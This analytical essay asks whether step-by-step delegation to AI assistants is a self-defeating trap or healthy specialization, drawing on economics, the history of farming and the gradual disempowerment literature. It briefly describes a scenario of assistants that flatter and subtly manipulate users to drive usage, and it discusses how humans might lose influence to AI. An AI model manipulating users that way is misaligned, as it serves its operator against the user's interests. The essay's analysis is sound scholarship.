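# When growing reliance on AI is a trap and when it is beneficial specialization

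## Background: delegating to AI one step at a time

People mostly hand work to AI systems one task at a time, and the tasks accumulate. Suppose someone who spends an hour a day on email asks an AI assistant to draft replies, which they read and send themselves. The drafts are good, so after a few weeks they let the assistant send routine replies without review. Then they let it decide which messages matter, and they see only the ones it ranks near the top. Many of those messages concern meetings, so they hand over their calendar next. After a year, the assistant also manages the household budget, paying bills, moving money into savings and canceling unused subscriptions.

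Each of these five decisions saved time and was sensible given what the person knew. An AI now manages most of the person's affairs, even though none of the five was a decision to let it do so.

We can't tell from this story whether the person has done well. Delegating these tasks may be like no longer growing one's own food, a chore that few people want back. Or they may have been better off in the second month, when they still saw every incoming message, and have since delegated too much without noticing.

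### How far people have got

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. When Gallup first asked, in 2023, 21% used it at least occasionally, according to North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026). The share of workplaces using AI is lower, at 25.0% of US establishments, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

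None of these surveys measures how much of anyone's work AI does, which is what matters for the email story. But Gallup found that among employees who use AI at work, 51% use it for writing and editing and only 16% for automation, which suggests that most users are near the first step. A few have gone much further. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of US workers use AI for their work at least monthly. By their own estimates, 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week with it and account for more than half of all the hours saved.

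### What goes along with a task

Delegation means letting someone or something else do a task or make a decision on one's behalf. The person who hands over the task is the principal, and whoever or whatever takes it on is the delegate. In the email story, the delegate is the AI assistant. Economists call the delegate the "agent", but in AI that word means a system that takes actions by itself, so "delegate" is less confusing.

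*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a job differs from merely dividing it into pieces, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) adds that people also hand over discretion, because they instruct AI agents in loose everyday language and the agent decides whatever the instruction leaves open. For example, "Deal with my inbox" leaves nearly everything open, including which messages count as urgent.

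The five steps therefore differ more than the person probably felt they did. A person can throw away a bad draft but can't unsend a bad email, a contrast that Tomašev and colleagues also draw. Letting the assistant rank messages hands over even more, because the person no longer sees what it left out.

Much delegation also fails immediately. Mittal and colleagues open with one user's complaint about having to watch an AI agent so closely that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone. That user has an obvious reason to stop. The cases are harder when the AI does the job well, because each step then encourages the user to take another.

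Unchosen cumulative delegation is a high level of delegation that someone reaches through many separate choices without ever choosing that level. Something like it appears in records of how programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a study by Anthropic. The difference may come from drift or from well-founded trust. Or the people who kept using the tool may be the ones who trusted it from the start.

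### How good steps can lead somewhere bad

Decades before AI assistants existed, psychologists explained how a series of improvements can leave someone worse off. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 17 people sat in front of two keys and a light. Whenever the light was on, pressing either key earned two cents, after which the light went off for a while. The subjects had ten minutes to earn as much as they could.

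The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often a person had pressed key 1 in the last ten presses. Pressing key 1 every time was the least efficient way to play, and earned about two thirds of what a person could make by always pressing key 2. None of the 17 people found the best strategy. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

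Their behavior is called melioration, which means repeatedly picking the option with the better return now and ignoring how that choice changes the returns of later ones. The longer waits they caused themselves are an internality, an effect of a choice on the chooser's own later returns that the chooser ignores. The word is modeled on "externality", the economists' term for an effect of a choice on other people that the chooser ignores. In the email story, an externality might be that a junior colleague who used to learn the business from the person's careful replies now gets competent, generic ones. An internality might be that the person gets a little slower at writing replies each time they don't write one.

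Herrnstein and colleagues also describe how such habits reinforce themselves. In their example, a workaholic's long hours make life at home worse, which makes the office more attractive by comparison, so the hours get longer. Delegation could work the same way. If the person's own skill gets rusty, the assistant looks better each month even if it hasn't improved.

The keys experiment is good evidence that people can fall into such a trap when there is one. But the experimenters built the penalty into the game and didn't tell the subjects about it, so the result isn't evidence that handing one's inbox to an AI has the same structure. Herrnstein and colleagues also don't claim that people always behave this way. People avoid drugs for fear of addiction and put up with dull exercise for later benefits, and someone who worries about getting rusty can write the occasional email by hand.

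Still, delegation is the sort of choice where one would expect trouble. In *Melioration*, Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) discuss choices that people spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, and note that people's complaints about their own choices seem to cluster there. How much someone exercises over a decade is the sum of many small decisions rather than the result of a single one, and the same is true of how much they delegate.

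One possible outcome is a primrose-path trap, a sequence of steps that each look better when taken but end in a state worse for the chooser than one they could have kept. The phrase comes from the study of addiction, where, according to the short web summary *Four interpretations*, it describes someone who enjoys each step and slips gradually into dependence. Applying it to AI doesn't imply that using AI is an addiction, since *Addiction and Choice* lists melioration among the principles that predict self-defeating behavior in general, including in people with nothing wrong with them.

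Beneficial specialization means giving up a task and the skill for it in a way that leaves the person better off, counting all later effects. Those effects include losing the skill, but the gains outweigh that loss.

### What intent alignment leaves open

Much of the worry about delegating to AI is that it will pursue something other than what the person delegating wants. Economists call the human version the principal-agent problem, in which an employee or contractor has their own motives and may hide information or cut corners. For AI, avoiding this problem is called intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do. An intent-aligned assistant can still misread an instruction, because the definition doesn't require skill.

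Does the question remain if the assistant in the email story is intent aligned and very good at its job? Such an assistant writes what the person would have wanted to write and does not try to take money from the bank account.

It doesn't, because a person can ask too much of an AI that does exactly what they ask. All five requests were sincere, and the assistant fulfilled each of them, but nobody asked the assistant or the person whether making all five was a good idea. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) similarly argues that intent alignment isn't enough for safety, since even systems that seek no power for themselves can leave people with fewer options and less capacity to act. It also predicts that AI systems built to satisfy human preferences will tend to change what people want, a much stronger claim that the email story doesn't depend on.

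The paper anticipates the reply that people want to stay capable, so an AI that really tried to do what they want would protect their abilities too. This reply has some force. If someone has said they want to stay on top of their finances, an aligned assistant should take that into account when they ask it to run the budget, and perhaps suggest a monthly review. But the person in the story never formed a view about how much to delegate in total. The assistant would have to guess that view and weigh its guess against a clear request from an adult. It might sometimes guess well, but a person who just wants the bills paid could reasonably find the suggestion irritating and switch it off.

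A similar gap appears at the scale of whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. It argues that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. The argument relies heavily on competition, in which a firm that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. The person with the inbox faces little such pressure but could still end up in a trap.

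### Why the path alone can't settle it

Suppose two neighbors buy the same assistant and delegate the same five tasks to it in the same order. This is beneficial specialization for one neighbor and a primrose-path trap for the other. An observer tries to tell which is which from full records of what each neighbor delegated, when they did so, and how pleased they were each time.

We can't tell which neighbor is in the trap from the share of their affairs they delegate, because it climbs towards 100 percent for both. We can't tell from their satisfaction either, because both would truthfully say at every step that the new arrangement looked better than the last one. In the trap, that apparent improvement is what leads the person to keep delegating more.

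Fading skill doesn't distinguish a trap from beneficial specialization, although it seems more promising because it sounds like damage. People who specialize successfully also lose skills, and the loss may just be a sensible result of no longer practicing what they don't need to do. The workaholic's spiral also occurs in both cases. Each neighbor compares the assistant with their own current ability, so the assistant's advantage grows as that ability declines, whether or not the decline is regrettable.

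The two cases can look the same from the first step to the last, so the difference between them must lie in facts that the record of steps leaves out. These include how each step changed the value of later choices and what the person could have kept by stopping earlier. The record also doesn't show whether the neighbor in the trap would be able to see the problem or get out.

Three conditions might mark the trap. The first is harm to one's later self, which occurs when each step reduces what the person can gain from later choices and they don't account for that loss when deciding. The second is losing the ability to judge the AI, which happens when the skill that fades is the one needed to tell good work from bad. The third is irreversibility, meaning that even after the person comes to prefer an earlier level of delegation, returning to it is impossible or too difficult to be worthwhile.

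Any one of these can hold without the others. A person may forget how to draw up a budget and still notice when the balance is wrong.

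## The argument that delegating to AI is ordinary division of labor

A defender of the person in the email story could point out that this person already relies on strangers for bread, electricity, medicine and clothes, and isn't troubled by being unable to produce them alone. Economists have explained since the eighteenth century why such reliance makes people richer. If handing an inbox to an AI is the same kind of reliance, there is little reason to suspect a trap.

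### Why it pays to divide work

*Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a small workshop that made pins. Making a pin took about eighteen operations, from drawing out, straightening and cutting the wire to putting the finished pins into paper. Ten men divided these operations among themselves, with some doing two or three each. They were poor and badly equipped, yet on a good day they made more than 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone might not make one pin in a day and certainly couldn't make twenty. By those figures, each man in the workshop made at least 240 times as many pins as he would have made alone and untrained.

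Part of that gain comes from training, since Smith's lone man had never learned the trade. Smith's figures for nails show the effect of practice. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who made them occasionally could make 800 to 1,000. Boys under twenty who had never done any other work made more than 2,300.

Smith added that specialized workers lose less time moving between jobs, and that people who do one thing all day tend to invent machines for it. One of his examples is a boy whose job was to open and close a valve on an early steam engine. He tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine so that the valve worked by itself, and went off to play with his friends. Hardly anyone would say he should have kept doing the job himself, even though he had delegated all of it.

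The division of labor that produces all this output also makes people depend on one another. A laborer's rough woolen coat took the work of shepherds, dyers, spinners and weavers, as well as the sailors who fetched the dyes and the miners who dug the ore for the shears. Smith concluded that even the poorest person in a civilized country relied on many thousands of others. He saw this dependence as the source of their comfort and didn't regret it.

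Smith's workers each get better at one thing. An AI might be better than its user at everything, which seems to leave the user with nothing to offer in exchange. David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), showed that both sides can gain from trade even then. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal each want a certain quantity of cloth and of wine. These are the numbers of workers each country needs for a year to make them:

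| | Cloth | Wine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Portugal needs fewer workers for either product. But suppose England makes the cloth for both countries, which takes 200 workers, and Portugal makes all the wine, which takes 160. If they swap half of what they made, each country has the same cloth and wine as before, and England has freed 20 workers and Portugal 10. This works because England gives up 1.2 units of cloth for every unit of wine it makes, while Portugal gives up about 0.9. Both countries gain if a unit of wine trades for any amount of cloth between those two. Economists call this comparative advantage.

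The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI. Suppose that in an hour an AI assistant can write 60 replies or draw up three project plans, while its user can write six replies or draw up two plans. In the time each takes to draw up one plan, the assistant could write 20 replies and the user only three. If the assistant's time is limited, the user should do the planning and leave the replies to the assistant, even though the assistant is faster at both.

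Alfred North Whitehead made a similar case for saving thought in *Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), using the example of mathematical notation. Before Europeans adopted Arabic numerals, dividing one whole number by another demanded the highest mathematical ability. Whitehead wrote that a Greek mathematician would have been astonished to learn that the whole population of Western Europe had learned to do it. He rejected the advice that people should always think about what they are doing, and held that civilization advances by "extending the number of important operations which we can perform without thinking". He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and should be saved for decisive moments. By the same reasoning, someone who lets an AI cancel their subscriptions has more thought left for decisions that matter.

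### How most people stopped producing food

Food is the best example for this side because people can't live without it. In 1850, an American farmer using a walking plow and planting by hand needed 30 to 35 hours to grow an acre of corn, and 64% of the workforce was in agriculture. That share fell to 41% in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*. By 2022, the 2.6 million farm jobs made up 1.2% of US employment (Kassel 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*).

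The remaining farmers specialized too. *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005) reports that the average farm produced 5.1 commodities in 1900 and 1.3 a century later. A farm that grows only corn or soybeans doesn't feed the family that runs it, so farmers now buy their groceries.

The defense of delegating to AI can use this history as follows:

1. People gave up producing food step by step, and nobody chose the outcome as a whole. It cost them a skill and left them wholly dependent on others.
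2. That outcome is not regrettable.
3. Delegating to AI is like giving up food production in the respects that matter.

If all three are true, then a high level of delegation to AI is not regrettable either.

The description of how people left farming is accurate. No American family in 1900 decided that its great-grandchildren would be unable to feed themselves. A son took a factory job, a daughter moved to town, and those who stayed bought a tractor and needed fewer workers. But much of the farming skill disappeared between generations because children never learned what their parents knew, whereas the person in the email story loses an ability they used to have and might miss.

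It is also hard to deny that the outcome is good for people who buy their food today. Many of them could afford a few acres and grow their own, and very few do. Families who lost their farms to creditors during the Depression had plenty to regret, but they were mourning a home and a livelihood rather than the fact that other people now grew their food. (The prehistoric adoption of farming would be a weaker example, since scholars dispute whether it made life better.)

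The food example alone shows that dependence, lost skill and the lack of an overall choice aren't enough to make an outcome bad, either separately or together. People who gave up producing food and now buy all of it are about as dependent as anyone can be. They also lost a skill, and nobody chose the change as a whole, yet their situation isn't bad.

Anyone who objects to heavy reliance on AI therefore has to show more than that users couldn't manage without it. Dependence isn't harmful in itself, but it can make other problems much worse.

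### Two early warnings about lost abilities

People have long worried that useful inventions would weaken the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will have the opposite effect, because people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise from having read a lot without understanding it.

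Thamus may well have been right about memory. Few literate people today can recite a long poem the way performers in societies without writing could. But almost nobody would give up writing to get that ability back. Thamus considered the ability that would fade but almost none of what people would do with written records. This is a good reason to be suspicious of warnings based only on what people lose. Some later warnings may still be right, though, because the benefits of the next invention may not outweigh the losses.

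Smith also warned about the division of labor, and his warning is harder to dismiss because he was its great defender. In the part of Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* reprinted as *Education of Workers*, he argued that people's minds are formed mostly by their ordinary work. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty, so he loses the habit of thinking and becomes, in Smith's words, "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". He can no longer judge many ordinary matters of private life, let alone his country's interests. Smith thought that in societies without much division of labor, everyone had varied work and most people could tell whether their leaders were any good.

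This seems to conflict with the pin workshop example, since Smith's first chapter credits the division of labor with most of the improvement in the skill and judgment used in work. Liberty Fund (2026) reconciles the two by noting that Smith didn't claim each worker's skill or judgment would grow. The workers' combined knowledge of pin-making can increase even if each of them knows less about it.

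Smith proposed to counter the harm from the division of labor with small parish schools, paid for partly by the public and partly by fees that even a laborer could afford. Children would learn to read, write and do accounts, with some geometry and mechanics. He also suggested that people should have to pass an examination before setting up in a trade. Rich countries later made schooling compulsory, so his prediction about what would happen without it never had a clean test. But his remedy is a useful precedent because it keeps the gains from specialization and repairs the damage separately.

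Smith's warning doesn't clearly apply to someone who delegates to an AI. The pin maker's day shrank to one repeated motion, while someone freed from email may have a more varied day than before. Smith saw little danger for wealthier people, whose work exercised their minds and left them leisure to learn other things. But the cause he described could also affect an office worker, because a user whose assistant resolves every difficulty before they see it gets no more practice at resolving difficulties than the pin maker did. It then matters a great deal how the user spends the saved time, which can't be judged from the number of tasks they delegate.

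### Why depending on farmers is tolerable

The defense still depends on the claim that delegating to AI is like leaving food production to farmers in the ways that matter. One way to test this claim is to ask why relying on farmers works so well and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

A large part of the answer is that people can mostly judge food for themselves. They notice stale bread, and they know whether they are still hungry. They can't see bacteria or pesticide residues, so they leave those to inspectors. AI work varies more in how easily users can judge it. A user can judge a draft reply by reading it, but can't judge how well the assistant ranked their messages without reading the ones at the bottom. Some AI work resembles what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers can't assess even after using them.

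This also limits what Whitehead's argument can justify. A commander who saves the cavalry for decisive moments must be able to recognize them. In the email story, the assistant decides which messages the person sees, so it strongly influences which moments the person treats as decisive. Arithmetic notation doesn't have this influence, since schoolchildren who divide by a routine method still choose what to divide and can check the answer by multiplying.

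Food also has many suppliers. Effland and Dimitri counted 2.1 million farms in the US around the start of this century, down from 5.7 million in 1900 but still far too many for any one farmer to exploit customers' dependence. Eaters are less well protected than that number suggests, because far fewer companies process and sell the food. Fewer companies develop AI models. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, describes the leading AI companies as relatively few. Users can still switch between them, but when millions of people rely on the same model, they can all get the same bad advice on the same day, while thousands of farms are unlikely to all sell bad food at once.

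Most people have lost the skill of growing food, but the country still has 2.6 million jobs that keep it in practice, so a city dweller who wanted to learn could find a teacher. Some human skills could disappear more completely if nearly everyone delegated them to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, which may be well before it does. That worry is reasonable for skills that take a decade to learn. But an AI can often teach the skill it has taken over, so the knowledge may remain easy to find even when few people have practiced it.

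Finally, farmers need customers. A farmer who won't sell has no income, and also depends on other people for fuel, machinery, medical care and groceries. Each side would lose something it needs if the other withdrew. Smith's account relies on this mutual dependence throughout, since each worker produces far more of one thing than they can use and exchanges the surplus with others in the same position. When only one party needs the other, the weaker party has much less protection. An AI system doesn't need its user's help to get food or medical care, so it matters a great deal whether dependence on AI would be mutual.

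### Being needed as a form of protection

Gradual disempowerment is a theory about what happens when dependence stops being mutual across a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. The paper treats the need for human work as the more important protection, and as easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

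Its example is coffee. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have money, mainly from working, and farmers, shippers and baristas want that money. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labor. If AI did most of that work, by default the money would stop going mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to supply what workers want.

The argument about governments is similar. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This need gave rulers reasons to educate people and listen to them, and it meant soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as an example of what happens when the need is weaker. These states live on income such as oil revenue, so they can listen to their citizens less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position.

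David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." History only partly supports this. Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment, since slave owners badly needed the people they enslaved and treated them horribly. People can also sometimes be treated well without being needed, as when modern welfare states spend heavily on retired people whose labor they no longer need. The stronger version of the claim is that needed people have leverage because they can strike, refuse orders or leave. Retired people have little of that leverage, but they live among working relatives and fellow voters who expect to grow old too.

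A defender of division of labor might answer that people will always be needed, because comparative advantage gives them something to trade even with an AI that is better at everything. But Ricardo's result depends on capital and workers not moving freely between countries. If they did, he noted, it would be best for English capitalists and for consumers in both countries to make both the cloth and the wine in Portugal. England kept its cloth industry in his example because investors were reluctant to send their money abroad. Nothing similar keeps investors from moving money out of wages and into computers.

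In the earlier example, the user had a role in planning because the assistant's time was limited. If anyone could run another copy of the assistant for a dollar an hour, and each copy drew up three plans an hour, a plan would cost 33 cents. The user, who draws up two plans an hour, could then charge no more than 67 cents an hour. The user would still have a comparative advantage in planning and could still find a buyer, but couldn't live on the pay. In practice, people might earn more from work that customers want a human to do, and computing power might stay expensive for a long time, but neither follows from comparative advantage.

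Past machines didn't push most wages down like this, partly because each one took over a narrow task and people could move into others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could also take over the more complex work that people used to move into. Their prediction is about a level of automation that hasn't arrived, so a person with a job delegating their inbox to AI isn't evidence for it.

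### Whether property and taxes could take the place of work

The main reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people could still own capital even if they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs could drive those wages down to the cost of running them, so most income would still go to human owners. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. The paper also argues that there is no competitive reason for AIs to own property, since an investor can let an AI trade without supervision and still keep the profits.

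Retired people already live much like this, on savings, investments and public pensions. Most could not defend their property by force against everyone who might want it, and they don't have to, because the law protects it.

But this reply applies far better to people who own a lot of capital than to everyone else. The notes acknowledge that only a small fraction of humans would have significant capital income by default, and that the likely result is a large concentration of economic power. They estimate that the chance of all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth of the chance of extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it offers little reassurance to people whose main asset is their ability to work.

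Such a person would have to rely on income from taxes, which governments control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could make the underlying problem worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their work. The danger is probably smaller in countries that already have strong institutions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though its government still relies on its citizens to do most of the country's work.

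Duvenaud answers the point about ownership with a historical comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. Yet it mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth and, as Duvenaud understands it, became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. English kings had also owned nearly everything and ended up as figureheads.

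The comparison shows that owning most of the old wealth doesn't guarantee a large share of the new. But it is a rather mild warning. The aristocrats lost influence to other people, many of them stayed comfortable, and few people today regret the change. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth but lose their share of influence. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Duvenaud told Wiblin that most people might live very well for a long time, with the danger coming later if a fast-growing machine economy began to compete with them for land or energy. He also admitted he had no decisive argument that people couldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever.

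*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and questions whether handing over decisions would be bad at all, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might make better decisions on their behalf. It also suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI. This is plausible while people can still see the problem and have the means to act, but less so if the process that creates the problem also takes away their leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

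None of this shows that the person in the email story has made a personal mistake. Delegating their email makes no measurable difference to whether society needs human workers, and refusing the assistant wouldn't protect their job. If widespread delegation does weaken everyone's position, each person's contribution is an externality, spread thinly over millions of others. So someone could specialize very successfully in a society that delegates far too much. The comparison with food could still hold for one person in today's economy, although it fails for society as a whole if AI takes over nearly all work.

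### The AI and the company that owns it

For that one person, whether one-sided dependence is a worry depends on whether the AI has aims of its own. Farmers rely on tractors that don't need them, and nobody finds that alarming. Mutual dependence matters between people because each of them has their own interests. If farmers needed nothing from their customers, they might neglect them or demand a great deal in return for food. An AI that wants nothing for itself has no reason to do either. An AI with aims of its own might, but the assistant in the email story is intent aligned.

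The company that owns the assistant does have an interest in revenue, and for now that makes it somewhat like a farmer, because it needs paying customers. The dependence is mutual as long as customers have money to spend and a rival to switch to. Like a supermarket chain, a large AI company is hardly affected by losing one customer but has to worry about many leaving at once.

The company's interests can still differ from the user's. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which companies sell assistants that flatter and subtly manipulate people into using them more. Such an assistant would serve the company rather than the user, so it wouldn't be intent aligned with the user. Intent alignment rules out this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't prevent the company from raising the price, changing the terms or closing the service down.

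Grocers could also raise their prices, but shoppers would buy bread elsewhere the same day. A person whose assistant has handled their messages, calendar and bills for a year would find it harder to switch, because a new assistant would have to learn how they like all of it done.

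## Whether it matters that nobody chose the whole path

Nobody chose the move away from farm work as a whole, and it still turned out well. In other cases the lack of a choice might be a warning sign, and the economist Alfred Kahn gave a well-known reason to think so.

### The trains that Ithaca lost

Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, drawing on Kahn's essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), retells how the small city of Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. In the 1950s, the trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weather. Many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to keep the service going and ended it in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

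Kahn didn't think anyone had acted foolishly. Someone who drove on a sunny day picked the better way to travel that day. The railway based its one large decision about the line on the sum of all those small ones. Kahn argued that a hundred customers can each make a choice and together bring about a result they would have voted against.

This can happen because riders pay only for the journeys they take. The line was also valuable on days when people didn't ride it, since they knew they could still leave town in a blizzard. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to use something whether or not one ever does. Suppose 2,000 residents would each pay up to $30 a year to keep the line, but each rides once a year for $5. The line is worth $60,000 a year to them but brings in only $10,000. If it costs $40,000 a year to run, it closes, even though it is worth more to residents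 than it costs.

A skill can have option value too. Someone who can still draw up a household budget can fall back on that skill if their assistant fails or triples in price. But no single month's budget is worth doing by hand just to stay in practice, so the person may lose the skill without ever deciding that it wasn't worth keeping.

The commuters' dismay is weak evidence that Ithaca would have voted to keep its trains. People can regret losing a railway without being willing to pay for it, and a fair vote would have required them to decide whether they were. Kahn claimed only that the sum of small decisions isn't *necessarily* what people would have voted for. Futility Closet goes further and describes the closure as an outcome that no one preferred, which is hard to believe of residents who never took the train.

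No single traveler in Ithaca could save the line by riding more often, so each had little reason to try. The person in the email story, by contrast, makes all the small decisions alone and bears most of the results, so they could change course if they noticed where those decisions were heading.

### Good outcomes that nobody planned

An older tradition views unplanned outcomes much more favorably. In 1767, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from human design. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who later used the phrase as an essay title, argued that such institutions can draw on more knowledge than any planner has. Philosophers call accounts of how they arise invisible-hand explanations, the subject of Ullmann-Margalit's *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978).

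Money is the standard example, and the explanation comes from the economist Carl Menger. Suppose a farmer wants shoes, but the shoemaker doesn't want the farmer's goat. The farmer swaps the goat for salt, which more people accept, and then swaps the salt for shoes. Each trade like this makes salt a little easier to pass on, so more people become willing to take it, until nearly everyone does. They now have money, although each of them only wanted to make the next trade easier.

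Languages and many cities also grew without anyone planning the whole, and hardly anyone would give them up for that reason. But people's separate choices can also add up to a result that few of them welcome. In Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, everyone is content to live in a mixed neighborhood as long as their own group isn't heavily outnumbered there. People who are heavily outnumbered move, which changes the balance in both the neighborhood they leave and the one they join, so others move too. The town can end up far more divided than anyone wanted.

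People often treat unplanned institutions as trustworthy. In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) argues that conservatives who use the invisible hand against social planners fail to distinguish two kinds of explanation. An aggregative explanation, such as Menger's, shows how individual actions combined to produce a pattern. An evolutionary explanation shows why a pattern lasts by describing how it helps the group that has it, since groups with worse arrangements would have changed them or died out.

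Only an evolutionary explanation gives any reason to think the pattern is useful, and evolution requires time and competition. English speakers have been trying out words for centuries and dropping those they don't need, but a household that an AI has managed for a year has gone through nothing comparable.

When someone chooses an outcome as a whole and knows roughly what it involves, their choice is some evidence that it suits them, though people sometimes choose badly. For example, someone who moves to the far north after several long visits has probably thought about the winters. If nobody chose the outcome, this evidence is missing, so there is more reason to examine the outcome itself. The lack of a choice doesn't count against the outcome, because people also come across good things by accident.

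Even an arrangement that has lasted for thousands of years may not have been good for the people who lived under it. Some practices last because the groups that adopt them grow and push out their neighbors. Farming may be the most important example.

### How the first farmers may have been trapped

People began to cultivate cereals about 12,000 years ago, but the economist Samuel Bowles found evidence that farming was not then an easier way to get food than foraging. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared the calories that recent foragers and recent farmers got per hour of work. The farmers used only hand tools and mostly had plenty of land. Their work included processing the grain and growing the part of the crop that they would lose in storage or keep as seed.

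Farming yielded an average of 1,041 calories an hour, 63% of foraging's average of 1,662. Farmers also wait months to eat what they grow, and they depend on fewer species, so one bad season can ruin them. Adjusting for this delay and risk lowered the figure to 58% or 59%.

These numbers are rough. They come from a few populations that differ widely, and in one of Bowles's two statistical tests, the gap fell slightly outside the usual 5% threshold for significance. But most of the known biases in the data favor farming. Modern crops are far better than the first ones. In wild einkorn, an early wheat, 46% of the harvest is edible, compared with 76% in the domesticated form. Recent foragers also live on poor land, because farmers took the best land long ago.

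Even if farming was less productive than foraging on average, a family could still gain by starting to farm. Bowles points out that a family that plants a small plot gives up only its least rewarding foraging. If its best foraging yields 2,500 calories an hour, its worst yields 600, and planting yields 1,000, it gets more food by replacing the worst hours with planting.

By the same reasoning, later steps would worsen the family's diet. Once the family farms most of the time, it does only its most productive foraging, so planting more would replace hours that yield 2,500 calories with hours that yield 1,000 or less. If the family took only steps that improved its diet, it should therefore have stopped partway to full farming. Bowles suggests that full farming spread for other reasons. Settled families could raise children more easily, so farming populations grew. Farmers also had stores and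 livestock to defend, which gave them reason to arm themselves, and their numbers helped them take over their neighbors' land.

Many early farmers were also smaller and less healthy than the foragers before them. In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987), Jared Diamond cited skeletons from Greece and Turkey. Average height there fell from about 5 feet 9 inches for men and 5 feet 5 inches for women near the end of the last ice age to 5 feet 3 inches and 5 feet by 3000 BC. Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* (2014) called the agricultural revolution history's biggest fraud and a luxury trap, in which people come to depend on each new comfort and take on new burdens to keep it. One of Harari's modern examples is email, which saved people the trouble of posting letters but left them with dozens of messages a day to answer.

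The evidence on health is less clear than these readings suggest. Bowles, writing in New Scientist (2011), noted that the first farmers may have been unhealthy because they lived close to one another and to their animals, rather than because farming was a worse way to produce food. Skeletons can also mislead because, as the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992, many diseases leave marks only on the bones of people who survive them for some time. So a cemetery with many damaged skeletons may belong to a population that coped with illness better than its neighbors.

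Whatever farming did to people's health, population growth made it hard to give up. Weisdorf's *Why did the First Farmers Toil?* models the process. When farming first becomes worthwhile, families that take it up have food to spare, so more of their children survive. But the larger population shares the same land, so each extra hour of work produces less food. The surplus shrinks until parents can once again raise only enough children to replace themselves. By then, there are too many people to go back to foraging.

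Weisdorf calls this an irreversible trap, because the farmers work longer hours than their foraging ancestors just to get by. The main modern evidence about foragers' hours comes from a 1960s study of the Dobe Bushmen of southern Africa, in which adults worked 12 to 19 hours a week. Critics object that this figure leaves out much of the work of preparing food and keeping house.

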